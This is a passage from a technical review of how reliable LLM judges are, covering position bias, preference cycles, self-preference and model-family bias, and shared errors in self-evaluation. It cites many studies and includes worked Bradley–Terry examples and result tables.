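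In a larger test, revising the harness lowered the agent's score when bad revisions weren't rejected. The test covered 236 tasks in five areas of office work, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent and Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer. The agent scored 65.8% without any revision, 66.5% with GUARD, and 56.1% with GUARD's gate removed.

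## Position bias, inconsistent verdicts and preference cycles

Every method described so far uses a judge's verdicts, so errors in those verdicts pass into the model's weights or instructions. One kind of error is easy to detect without human labels, by running a comparison twice and swapping the two answers the second time. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, it has picked a different text each time, so at least one verdict is wrong unless the answers are equally good. The tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt is called *position bias*.

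### How often verdicts change, and in which direction

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two measures. *Position consistency* is how often the judge picks the same answer after the two answers swap positions. *Preference fairness* is how much the judge favours one position. Both are necessary because two judges can be inconsistent equally often, while one splits its inconsistent verdicts evenly between the positions and the other always favours the second position in those cases.

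*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on pairs from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries, showing each pair in both orders. The table counts the pairs whose verdict depended on the order. The last column covers mixed patterns, such as a winner in one order and a tie in the other.

| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First answer both times | Second answer both times | Mixed |
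|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had fewer order-dependent verdicts and a much weaker lean.

The direction of position bias can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, but this shows bias only if the better answers didn't come first more often. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) avoided that problem by showing every pair in both orders to six small judges, which compared school texts for ease of understanding and student essays for quality. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict depended on the order, it favoured the first text 97% of the time for school texts and 3% of the time for essays. A correction estimated on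 one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

The rate of inconsistent verdicts also varies widely between models. On 1,120 answer pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 25.3% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that on one dataset of long outputs, GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders on 78.7% of pairs. Random choice would do so on only about half of the pairs, so a rate this high points to a strong effect of position, not just random verdicts.

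### Why identical answers hide the bias

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on 50 pairs of identical answers. It found position effects of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, calculated as the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. However, the test allowed ties, so a judge that recognises two copies of the same text can declare a tie and score 0, no matter how strongly position affects its verdicts when the texts differ.

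In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that their LLM judges always declared a tie between identical answers, but all showed strong position bias when the answers differed.

Soumik distinguishes position bias, as measured on identical answers, from *position sensitivity*, the tendency to change a verdict when the answers are swapped. Claude Sonnet 4 judged MT-Bench pairs in both orders, and disagreements between the two verdicts were counted as ties. Ties made up 32.8% of the results. Some of these may be pairs that the judge called a tie both times, but the figure fell to 12.5% with a more detailed judging prompt, so many probably came from disagreements. Sensitivity is the more relevant measure for a policy learning from its own outputs, because those outputs are rarely identical.

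### A worked example

Adding one term to the Bradley–Terry model describes position bias:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(*d* + *b*)

Here *d* is the first answer's latent quality minus the second's, and *b* is the position effect, which favours the first answer when positive and the second when negative. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this model for 21 judges and finds that *b* varies considerably in both size and sign.

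Suppose one answer is better by 0.4 and *b* is 1. When the better answer comes first, it wins with probability σ(0.4 + 1), or 80%. When it comes second, it wins with probability σ(0.4 − 1), or 35%. Without position bias, it would win 60% of the time in either place. Averaging the two orders gives 58%, which is close to 60% even though each order alone is off by at least 20 points.

If the two calls are independent, they can turn out in four ways:

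| Result of the two calls | Probability |
|---|---|
| Better answer both times | 28% |
| Worse answer both times | 13% |
| First position both times | 52% |
| Second position both times | 7% |

A program that keeps only the pairs where both verdicts pick the same answer keeps about 41% of pairs, and the better answer wins 69% of those. In this model, position bias doesn't affect the 69%. It raises the chance of a right verdict in one order and lowers it in the other, and *b* cancels out of the odds that an agreed verdict is right, which are *e*^(2*d*). An unbiased judge asked twice would also be right on 69% of its agreed verdicts, but it would agree on 52% of pairs, so the bias leaves the program with less data.

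Real calls are not fully independent. A judge that misreads a fact in one answer may do so in both orders, and then the second call adds little evidence.

Zhang and colleagues' bias parameter is half of *b*, so their estimates imply that *b* is about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ignoring ties, a judge with *b* = −4.7 would pick the second of two equally good answers 99% of the time.

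### The effect of close quality

In the model, swapping the order of the answers changes which one is more likely to win whenever the gap in quality is smaller than the position effect. Judges should therefore be least consistent on close pairs, and Brocai and Becker found this with all six judges. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the same text in both orders. "Close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest gap in human ratings, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest.

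| Judge | School texts, close | School texts, far | Essays, close | Essays, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72 | 90 | 74 | 85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66 | 96 | 62 | 84 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70 | 92 | 65 | 94 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73 | 97 | 77 | 94 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9 | 46 | 19 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57 | 96 | 78 | 95 |

Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking. If two texts are almost equally good, putting them in the wrong order is a small mistake, and comparisons with clearly better and worse texts still put both in roughly the right place. Their most extreme example, Gemma-3-4B, was consistent on only 22% of all school-text pairs, but its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the human ranking. GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%, reached 0.69.

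This is less reassuring for self-comparison. Two outputs from the same policy for the same prompt are usually close in quality, so a training group may contain few pairs far enough apart to settle the ranking. GRPO can also produce a full-sized update from the order of near-equal outputs. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and when the compared systems perform similarly.

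### Remedies and their price

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. Designers must also decide how to handle pairs whose two verdicts disagree. Soumik counted every disagreement as a tie. On MT-Bench, this raised the five judges' agreement with people by about 1 to 5 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11 points, because a tie there always counts as an error.

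Discarding pairs does less harm in training than in such a benchmark, since it only forgoes an update, which is better than making a harmful one from a wrong verdict. But judging each pair twice uses calls that could have judged other pairs. In the worked example, 200 calls can judge 100 pairs in both orders, leaving 28 right verdicts and 13 wrong ones after filtering. Using the same calls to judge 200 pairs once each, in random order, gives 116 right verdicts and 84 wrong ones. That is a larger surplus of right verdicts over wrong ones (32 instead of 15), but with much more noise. Random order at least stops the bias from consistently favouring the same kind of answer.

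*Averaging probabilities* keeps pairs that a filter would discard, and it can raise accuracy considerably (see the section on reading verdicts). It works only if the probabilities distinguish strong preferences from weak ones. If a judge gives an answer 0.99 in one order and 0.01 in the other, the average is 0.5, the same as for two opposite verdicts. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports that 74% of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities for comparisons of political parties were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% for Qwen3.8-27B.

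Averaging the probabilities also distorts the gaps in quality. In the example, the 58% average corresponds to a gap of 0.32 instead of the true 0.4, a reduction of about a fifth. A true gap of 4 would shrink by only about a tenth, to 3.58. Cai and colleagues point out that because the reduction is uneven, a single Bradley–Terry scale generally can't fit the averaged probabilities. Averaging the log-odds avoids this. The log-odds are 1.4 in one order and −0.6 in the other, so their mean equals the true gap of 0.4.

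*Estimating the bias* treats the position effect *b* as an unknown to solve for along with the answers' qualities. Judging a pair in one order can't separate the two, because the first answer might win on either quality or position. Zhang and colleagues prove that judging the pair in both orders is enough, given the judge's probabilities. Cai and colleagues prove that one order per pair is sometimes enough. Suppose answer *X* comes first against *Y*, *Y* first against *Z*, and *Z* first against *X*. The three gaps in quality add up to zero, so the three log-odds of the first answer winning add up to 3*b*. A round robin can therefore reveal the bias with only one order per pair, if the orders are suitably mixed.

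This method also assumes that the position effect is the same for every pair. When Cai and colleagues let the effect vary more between pairs in a simulation, their method's rank correlation with the true ranking fell from about 0.98 to 0.93, which was still better than ignoring the order. In tests on real data, they used the five judges whose verdicts changed most often and showed them almost all pairs in only one order. Pooling the verdicts and ignoring their order then gave much worse predictions of human preferences, while predictions from the method that estimated the bias remained stable.

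*Rewarding consistency* during training is meant to remove the bias from the judge itself. Pan and colleagues describe reinforcement learning that rewards a judge both for being correct and for giving the same verdict in both orders. *FairJudge* (2026) also trains for consistency across evaluation settings. SERL's verdict reward, by contrast, required only agreement with the judge's own overall ranking.

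Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably make its verdicts more consistent. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out the explanation reduced the most extreme differences between the two presentation orders, even when the average difference grew. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found instead, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, that step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but made the judge's preferences contradict one another more often.

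### Consistency is not correctness

As with SERL's verdict reward, a consistent verdict isn't necessarily correct. Swapping the order of the answers detects only errors that depend on position, so a judge that always prefers the longer answer passes this test every time. The reward that Pan and colleagues describe therefore also includes correctness, which requires some pairs for which the correct verdict is known.

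Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, Brocai and Becker measured how well a judge's consistency predicts its accuracy, meaning how closely its ranking matches the human one. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It was 0.25 for close pairs and 0.90 for far pairs. A judge may still be good if its verdicts on nearly equal texts are inconsistent, but probably not if they are inconsistent when people see an obvious difference. With only 12 data points, and texts written by people for school, the exact correlations may not hold for a model's outputs.

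### Preference cycles

A judge can also be inconsistent across three answers. If it prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, its preferences are *non-transitive*. The three verdicts form a *cycle*, and no ranking can agree with all of them. A judge that picked every winner at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles.

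Xu and colleagues measured non-transitivity on instructions from AlpacaEval. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of how similar the models were, not far below the rate for random verdicts. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports non-transitivity rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

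Even when few triples are cycles, many groups can contain at least one. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, depending on the judge. But eight summaries form 56 triples, and 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. For one judge assessing fluency, 67% of documents did. GRPO also commonly uses groups of eight, so cycles will probably occur regularly in a training run that compares every pair.

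The rate of preference cycles depends on how researchers treat ties. When Brocai and Becker counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order, the share of strict cycles was 0.0% for every judge. Instead, in some triples *a* tied with *b* and *b* tied with *c*, but *a* beat *c*. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts this pattern as a violation of transitivity. The pattern made up between 4% and 29% of triples in Brocai and Becker's tests, but it need not be an error, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

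Position bias can create cycles or hide them. With three equally good answers and a position effect of 1, the chance of a cycle is 41% if each answer comes first once, as in the arrangement for estimating the bias. It drops to 20%, lower than for random verdicts, if the program always lists the answers in the same order, with *a* before *b* and both before *c*. As in SERL without order swapping, a fixed order makes a biased judge look coherent. A low cycle rate is therefore meaningful only if the program varies or balances the order.

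Non-transitive preferences can have causes other than position bias. Xu and colleagues found them with GPT-4-Turbo even on instructions where swapping the order of the outputs changed none of the verdicts. They suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, as in the earlier example of harness versions A to D. Balancing the order reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo compared with assigning the order at random, but slightly increased it for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

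### What cycles do to rankings and rewards

Non-transitive preferences make a ranking depend on the choice of opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single baseline model, and repeated this with each of the 20 as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists, even though average win rates over all the instructions contained no cycles. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Small discrepancies like this can reorder models with similar win rates, although sampling noise may account for some of them.

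Comparing every pair of models in a round robin and ranking them by Bradley–Terry scores reduced the effect of preference cycles on the ranking. With a correction for answer length, this method's rank correlation with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena was 0.964, compared with 0.950 for AlpacaEval, which compares every model with a single baseline.

In training, the effect of a cycle depends on how the program turns verdicts into updates. Suppose *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*. In a round robin, each answer wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same reward. If DPO trains on all three pairs, the initial gradients also cancel, because each answer is preferred once and rejected once. In a knockout, however, one answer must win. If *a* and *b* meet first, *a* wins and then loses to *c*. Whichever answer sits out the first round wins the tournament, so the draw alone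 determines the reward unless the program combines results from several reshuffled brackets.

Removing cycles after the fact seems to help little. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles, then ranked eight systems from the result. Compared with ranking by simple win rates, this agreed with the human ranking on one more pair of systems for one judge, one fewer for another, and the same number for the other two.

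## Self-preference, and what remains of it when both answers are the judge's own

Judging a pair in both orders exposes position bias but not *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, because the same text wins each time. Self-preference can distort any comparison between the judge's own answer and someone else's. It may also distort a comparison between two of the judge's own answers, depending on its cause, which researchers still dispute.

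The best-known early evidence is in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 each compared pairs of summaries of news articles, one its own and the other by another model or a person. All three tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly when a person had written the other one.

The experiment had no human ratings of quality, but the judges' verdicts can be compared with each other. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 applied the same standard and GPT-4 gave its own summaries an average probability of 0.6, GPT-3.5 should give its own summaries 0.4. The two figures added up to more than 1 for every pair of models. The judges in each pair therefore applied different standards, each favouring its own summaries, but the sums can't show which judge was wrong.

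Panickssery and colleagues also asked the models which summary they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. A model's preference for its own text rose roughly linearly with its ability to identify that text. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. The correlation doesn't prove this, as they acknowledge, because a third factor could make a text both easier to identify and more appealing to the judge.

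### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

A model that often prefers its own answers may be judging accurately, because a good model often writes the better answer. If its answers are better than a rival's on 80 of 100 questions, a perfect judge would choose them 80 times.

Human preferences only partly solve this problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as judge agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-point difference was the largest among eight models, three of which slightly favoured other models' answers.

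But people had preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 pairs. The other 278 may include many close calls, where any judge would often disagree with the voters. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. The voters preferred GPT-3.5's direct answer, but GPT-4 chose its own, which could just be a difference in taste.

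Good judgment is easier to separate from bias on tasks with known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and called self-preference *legitimate* when the judge's own answer was correct and *harmful* when it was wrong.

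The results for Qwen2.5-72B show why both figures are necessary. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, 96.6% of its verdicts for its own answer were legitimate. Yet when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both can be true because the model was rarely wrong. If its answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs and it always chooses it, three or four harmful choices in the other four pairs produce roughly these figures.

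Stronger models were better judges overall but tended to be worse at rejecting their own mistakes, especially on mathematics and factual questions. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. It could also be a selection effect, because the few questions that a strong model gets wrong are likely to be unusually hard, both to answer and to judge.

### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

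Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this difficulty. They begin by defining bias as the average probability that the judge gives to its own answers, minus the share of pairs in which those answers really are better. This splits into two parts:

bias = (1 − *a*) · *s*₀ − *a* · (1 − *s*₁)

Here *a* is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. The judge gives its own answer an average probability of *s*₁ when that answer is better and *s*₀ when it is worse. The first product is *unearned credit* and the second is *unrecognised merit*.

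Suppose the judge's answer is better in 80% of pairs, and the judge gives it a probability of 0.95 in those pairs and 0.5 in the others. Unearned credit is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, and unrecognised merit is 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04. The bias is the difference, 0.06. Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on *s*₀ because a judge that often underrated its own good answers could have zero bias while still giving its bad answers plenty of credit.

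A high *s*₀ need not come from favouritism. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the solution, and if it then guesses, its own wrong answer wins half the time. The control therefore replaces the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model, meaning one that also loses to the same reference answer. The judge compares this substitute with the reference, and the measure becomes:

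excess = P(judge picks its own bad answer) − P(judge picks another model's bad answer)

If a judge gives its own wrong answers an average 50% probability of being correct and other models' wrong answers 45%, at most five percentage points can come from a preference for its own text.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 pairs. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The findings were similar when the substitute had to contain the same wrong answer as the judge's or come from a model of similar overall ability.

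On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, the effect reversed. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less support than it gave other models' inferior summaries, depending on the dataset. This reversal depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior.

The remaining self-preference was uneven. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges, in percentage points. "Raw" is the average probability the judge gave to its own wrong answer, and "excess" is what remained after subtracting the control.

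| Judge | MMLU, raw | MMLU, excess | MATH500, raw | MATH500, excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 2.8 | 48.1 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 10.3 | 49.7 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0 | 12.9 | 35.7 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6 | 17.1 | 49.1 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 19.3 | 54.1 | 20.0 |

On MMLU, the excess rises steadily with size. The results for MATH500 are more erratic, partly because good models make few mistakes to study. The largest judge had only 20 wrong answers on MATH500 and 50 on MMLU. The excess also rises with size on AlpacaEval's open-ended questions, where samples were much larger, from −2.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter judge to 11.9 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU but −3.8 on MATH500, so the tendency depends on the task as well as the model.

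Written reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce harmful self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning reduced it, but Roytburg and colleagues, with the control in place, found that it fell in some cases and rose in others, particularly for Qwen models.

### Does self-preference grow with ability?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 out of 10. Each model then compared its own answers with equally rated ones from other models. The main measure is how often a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus a baseline from comparisons between other models' answers.

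Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, choosing them in both orders 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own least, choosing them in both orders 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread on a set of difficult requests. Depending on the judge, scores for its own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above what the other judges gave.

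Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) said the work by Yang and colleagues showed that smarter models are not fairer judges and that greater ability often comes with more bias. The results support the first claim better than the second. Yang and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. Several strong models favoured their own answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned against its own, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 was almost neutral.

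This doesn't conflict with Roytburg and colleagues' main result. The 10.4% is a share of a total, so a few judges could still be strongly biased. Yang and colleagues' 20 bias scores average about 0.02, although LongCat-Flash-Chat scores 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores −0.23. In both studies, self-preference is small on average but large in particular models. The studies differ on whether self-preference grows with ability, but the clearest growth comes from one family, Qwen2.5, while Yang and colleagues' 20 models come from many families.

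*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, seems to contradict both by finding less bias in larger models. It compared judges' verdicts with the majority opinion of three strong models. By that standard, Qwen2.5-0.5B overstated its own win rate by 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version by only 2.1. But the opponent was Llama-3.1-70B, which a model with half a billion parameters will rarely beat, so a judge that guessed at random would also greatly overstate its win rate by awarding itself half the wins. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to AlpacaEval answers, the smallest Qwen model's excess was −0.2 points, so its apparent bias came from poor judging.

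Yang and colleagues intend their baseline to remove general preferences, such as a liking for long answers, but their definition prevents this. It counts each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer taking a turn as the one the judge might choose. The baseline is therefore always half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever the judge likes. A judge that prefers bulleted lists in anyone's writing, and also writes them, would still appear to prefer itself. Some of the measured bias may be a preference for a style that the judge also uses.

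Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having judges choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. This method reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that had shown high levels of it.

### Authorship labels and model families

A judge's preference can depend more on the authorship label in the prompt than on who wrote the text. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the source labels on one set of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labeled as its own. On the other set, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

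Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated their own and one another's sets on a scale from 1 to 7. When the sets were not labeled as the judge's own or another model's, seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average scores. The preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose ratings hardly varied (at least 81% fell on two adjacent scores).

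They then labelled each set as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. A judge's own sets averaged 4.92 when labelled as its own and 4.50 when labelled as another model's. For sets from other models, the averages were almost identical, at 4.91 and 4.48. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, so the scores depended on the label rather than the real author.

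Judges can also favor answers from other models by the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,312 verdicts from judges in four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No judge compared its own outputs. Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse, so comparing how each judge treated the four families made Qwen seem strongly biased and Yi not at all. The researchers therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. In every case, the judge from that family supported them more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and by 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, also found a preference for related models in most cases, after accounting for human opinions and the verdicts of six unrelated judges.

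A judge from the policy's own model family is therefore only partly independent. Its preference for outputs from that family can inflate the policy's results when they are compared with an unrelated model's, as in many benchmarks, because the preference can benefit only the policy.

### What cancels when both answers are the judge's own

When both answers come from the judge, the effect of self-preference depends on whether it helps them equally. *Beyond the Surface* treats a judge's score for an answer *y* as its true quality *Q*(*y*) plus a bias *b*(*y*). Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives:

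P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = σ( *Q*(*y*₁) − *Q*(*y*₂) + *b*(*y*₁) − *b*(*y*₂) )

What follows in this part is reasoning from the formula, not an experimental finding.

If the judge gives all its own answers the same bonus, *b*(*y*₁) and *b*(*y*₂) cancel when it compares two of them. Suppose the bonus is 1 and another model's answer is better than the judge's by 0.5. The judge will choose its own, worse answer with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. If both answers are its own and differ by 0.5, it will choose the better one 62% of the time, as an unbiased judge would.

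The effect of authorship labels also cancels when both answers carry the same label or none, as does a constant bonus for answers from the judge's model family. In *Tournament-GRPO*, for example, a large Qwen model compares reports that all come from one small Qwen policy. Self-preference is less likely to cancel when a model compares its answers with those of an earlier version, since its own answers may be more familiar to it.

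Self-preference can still affect a comparison between two of the judge's own answers if its strength varies from one answer to the other, and there is some evidence that it does. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges prefer their own text because it is more predictable to them. They measured predictability with *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words of a text. Most of the models they tested chose the answer with lower perplexity more often than human voters did. For all but two of the original six models, this pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written the answer. They could not test GPT-4, the model with the largest self-preference, because its perplexity values were unavailable.

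Awuni and colleagues found a similar connection across model families. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token in their own family's answers as to each token in another family's. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Familiarity may still not cause the preference, because the same features could make a text both more predictable and better in the judge's view.

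If familiarity does earn a bonus, it favours the most typical of a model's own answers. Let ℓ(*y*) be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and λ the strength of the effect. Then:

P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = σ( *Q*(*y*₁) − *Q*(*y*₂) + λ · [ℓ(*y*₁) − ℓ(*y*₂)] )

Suppose an unusual essay is better than a conventional one by 0.4, but its average log-probability is lower by 0.5. The judge prefers the unusual essay 60% of the time when λ = 0, but only 41% of the time when λ = 1.5.

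I chose that λ to make the effect easy to see.

The measured effect is smaller. In Awuni and colleagues' data, a log-probability advantage of one standard deviation would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to about 54%. Two answers from one policy probably also differ less in familiarity than answers from different models. But the bias always favours the more typical answer, so it could add up over many updates.

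Favouring the typical answer is reasonable when a question has one correct answer and the model usually finds it. It is riskier for research ideas, stories and essays, where an unusual answer may be valuable because the model seldom produces it.

**Shared errors.** Mistakes that the writer and the judge share don't cancel either. Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for a treaty and uses it in seven of ten drafts. When it compares a draft with the wrong year to one with the right year, it may treat the right year as the error. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum about *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* explains that evaluating an answer implicitly involves answering the question again and checking whether the results match, and that two runs of one model are more likely to match than runs of two different models.

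The Decoder, a technology news site, describes research in which judges tended to favour models whose errors resembled their own. That resemblance is greatest when a policy judges itself.

Roytburg and colleagues' 10.4% is less reassuring for training than it appears, because their control removes any credit that the judge would also give to another model's wrong answer. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, and other models' wrong answers about 43%. The 43% isn't self-preference, but a policy trained on these verdicts would still learn from it. These errors can be corrected with outside information, such as a source text or a reference solution, but not by removing the author's name.

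### Tests on a model's own answers

The most direct test is whether a model can pick the best of its own answers. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models write several answers to each question and choose one, then compared its score with that of an answer picked at random from the same set. The tasks covered school mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions.

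In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random pick. The tests used a 5% significance level, at which chance alone would produce about three significant results in 56 experiments. Llama 3 70B's accuracy in mathematics was 77.7% with random picks and 78.8% with its own choices. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on general knowledge fell from 37.1% with random picks to 20.2% with its own choices. When a model failed to name a valid choice, it received the score of the worst answer in the set, which may explain part of such losses.

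These results fit the idea of shared errors but don't establish it, because a judge that chose at random would also do no better than random picks. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they chose from a whole list at once instead of comparing pairs. Later loops such as SERL did improve their policies with self-comparison, so these results don't rule out a model learning from its own verdicts.

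In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models repeatedly criticise and revise their own answers, keeping a revision only if the model itself scored it higher. For each of three models, a graduate student scored 50 initial translations from Yoruba into English and 50 from after ten rounds of revision, on a scale from −25 to 0. The table shows how far, on average, each model's scores for its own translations exceeded the human scores.

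| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |

The translations' human scores did not measurably improve. In one example, the original sentence was about four-month-old mice, but GPT-4's first translation mentioned four rats. Two revisions changed the wording but kept the error. GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both times.

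All the drafts were the model's own, so a constant bonus would have inflated every score equally. The growing gap shows that the errors in the model's scores varied from draft to draft, but it doesn't show that familiarity was responsible. Keeping a revision only when its score rises also selects revisions that the model overrated by chance, so the gap would grow even if the errors were purely random.

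Revision did help when the faults were easy to find. In another task, the model had to write a text containing about 30 given concepts, and a program checked whether any were missing. GPT-3.5 Turbo included all of them in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% by the fifth round. Progress then stalled, and the model's assessments of its texts had become more favorable much faster than the texts had improved.

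Hiding the model's reasoning from the judge may prevent some shared errors. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that visible reasoning could mislead a judge about whether an answer was correct. The pattern was similar whether a model judged its answer immediately after writing it or acted as a separate judge. Behavioral Self-Rewarding already hides the reasoning from its judge.

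To isolate the effect of familiarity, a test could use pairs of answers from one policy to questions with known answers, where the policy gives the correct answer a lower probability than the wrong one. The policy and an unrelated model of similar accuracy would both judge each pair. If the policy chose the wrong answer more often than the other model did, the difference would measure the combined effect of familiarity and shared errors. Rewording the wrong answer to make it less probable, without changing its content, would then help to separate the two.

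## Length, formatting and language

If a judge favors its own writing by a constant amount, that bias cancels when it compares two of its own answers. A preference for long or neatly formatted answers still affects the comparison, because two outputs of the same policy can differ in length and formatting. In a single evaluation, this preference shifts a score by a limited amount. But training can change how the policy writes, so the preference pushes it toward longer or more neatly formatted answers.

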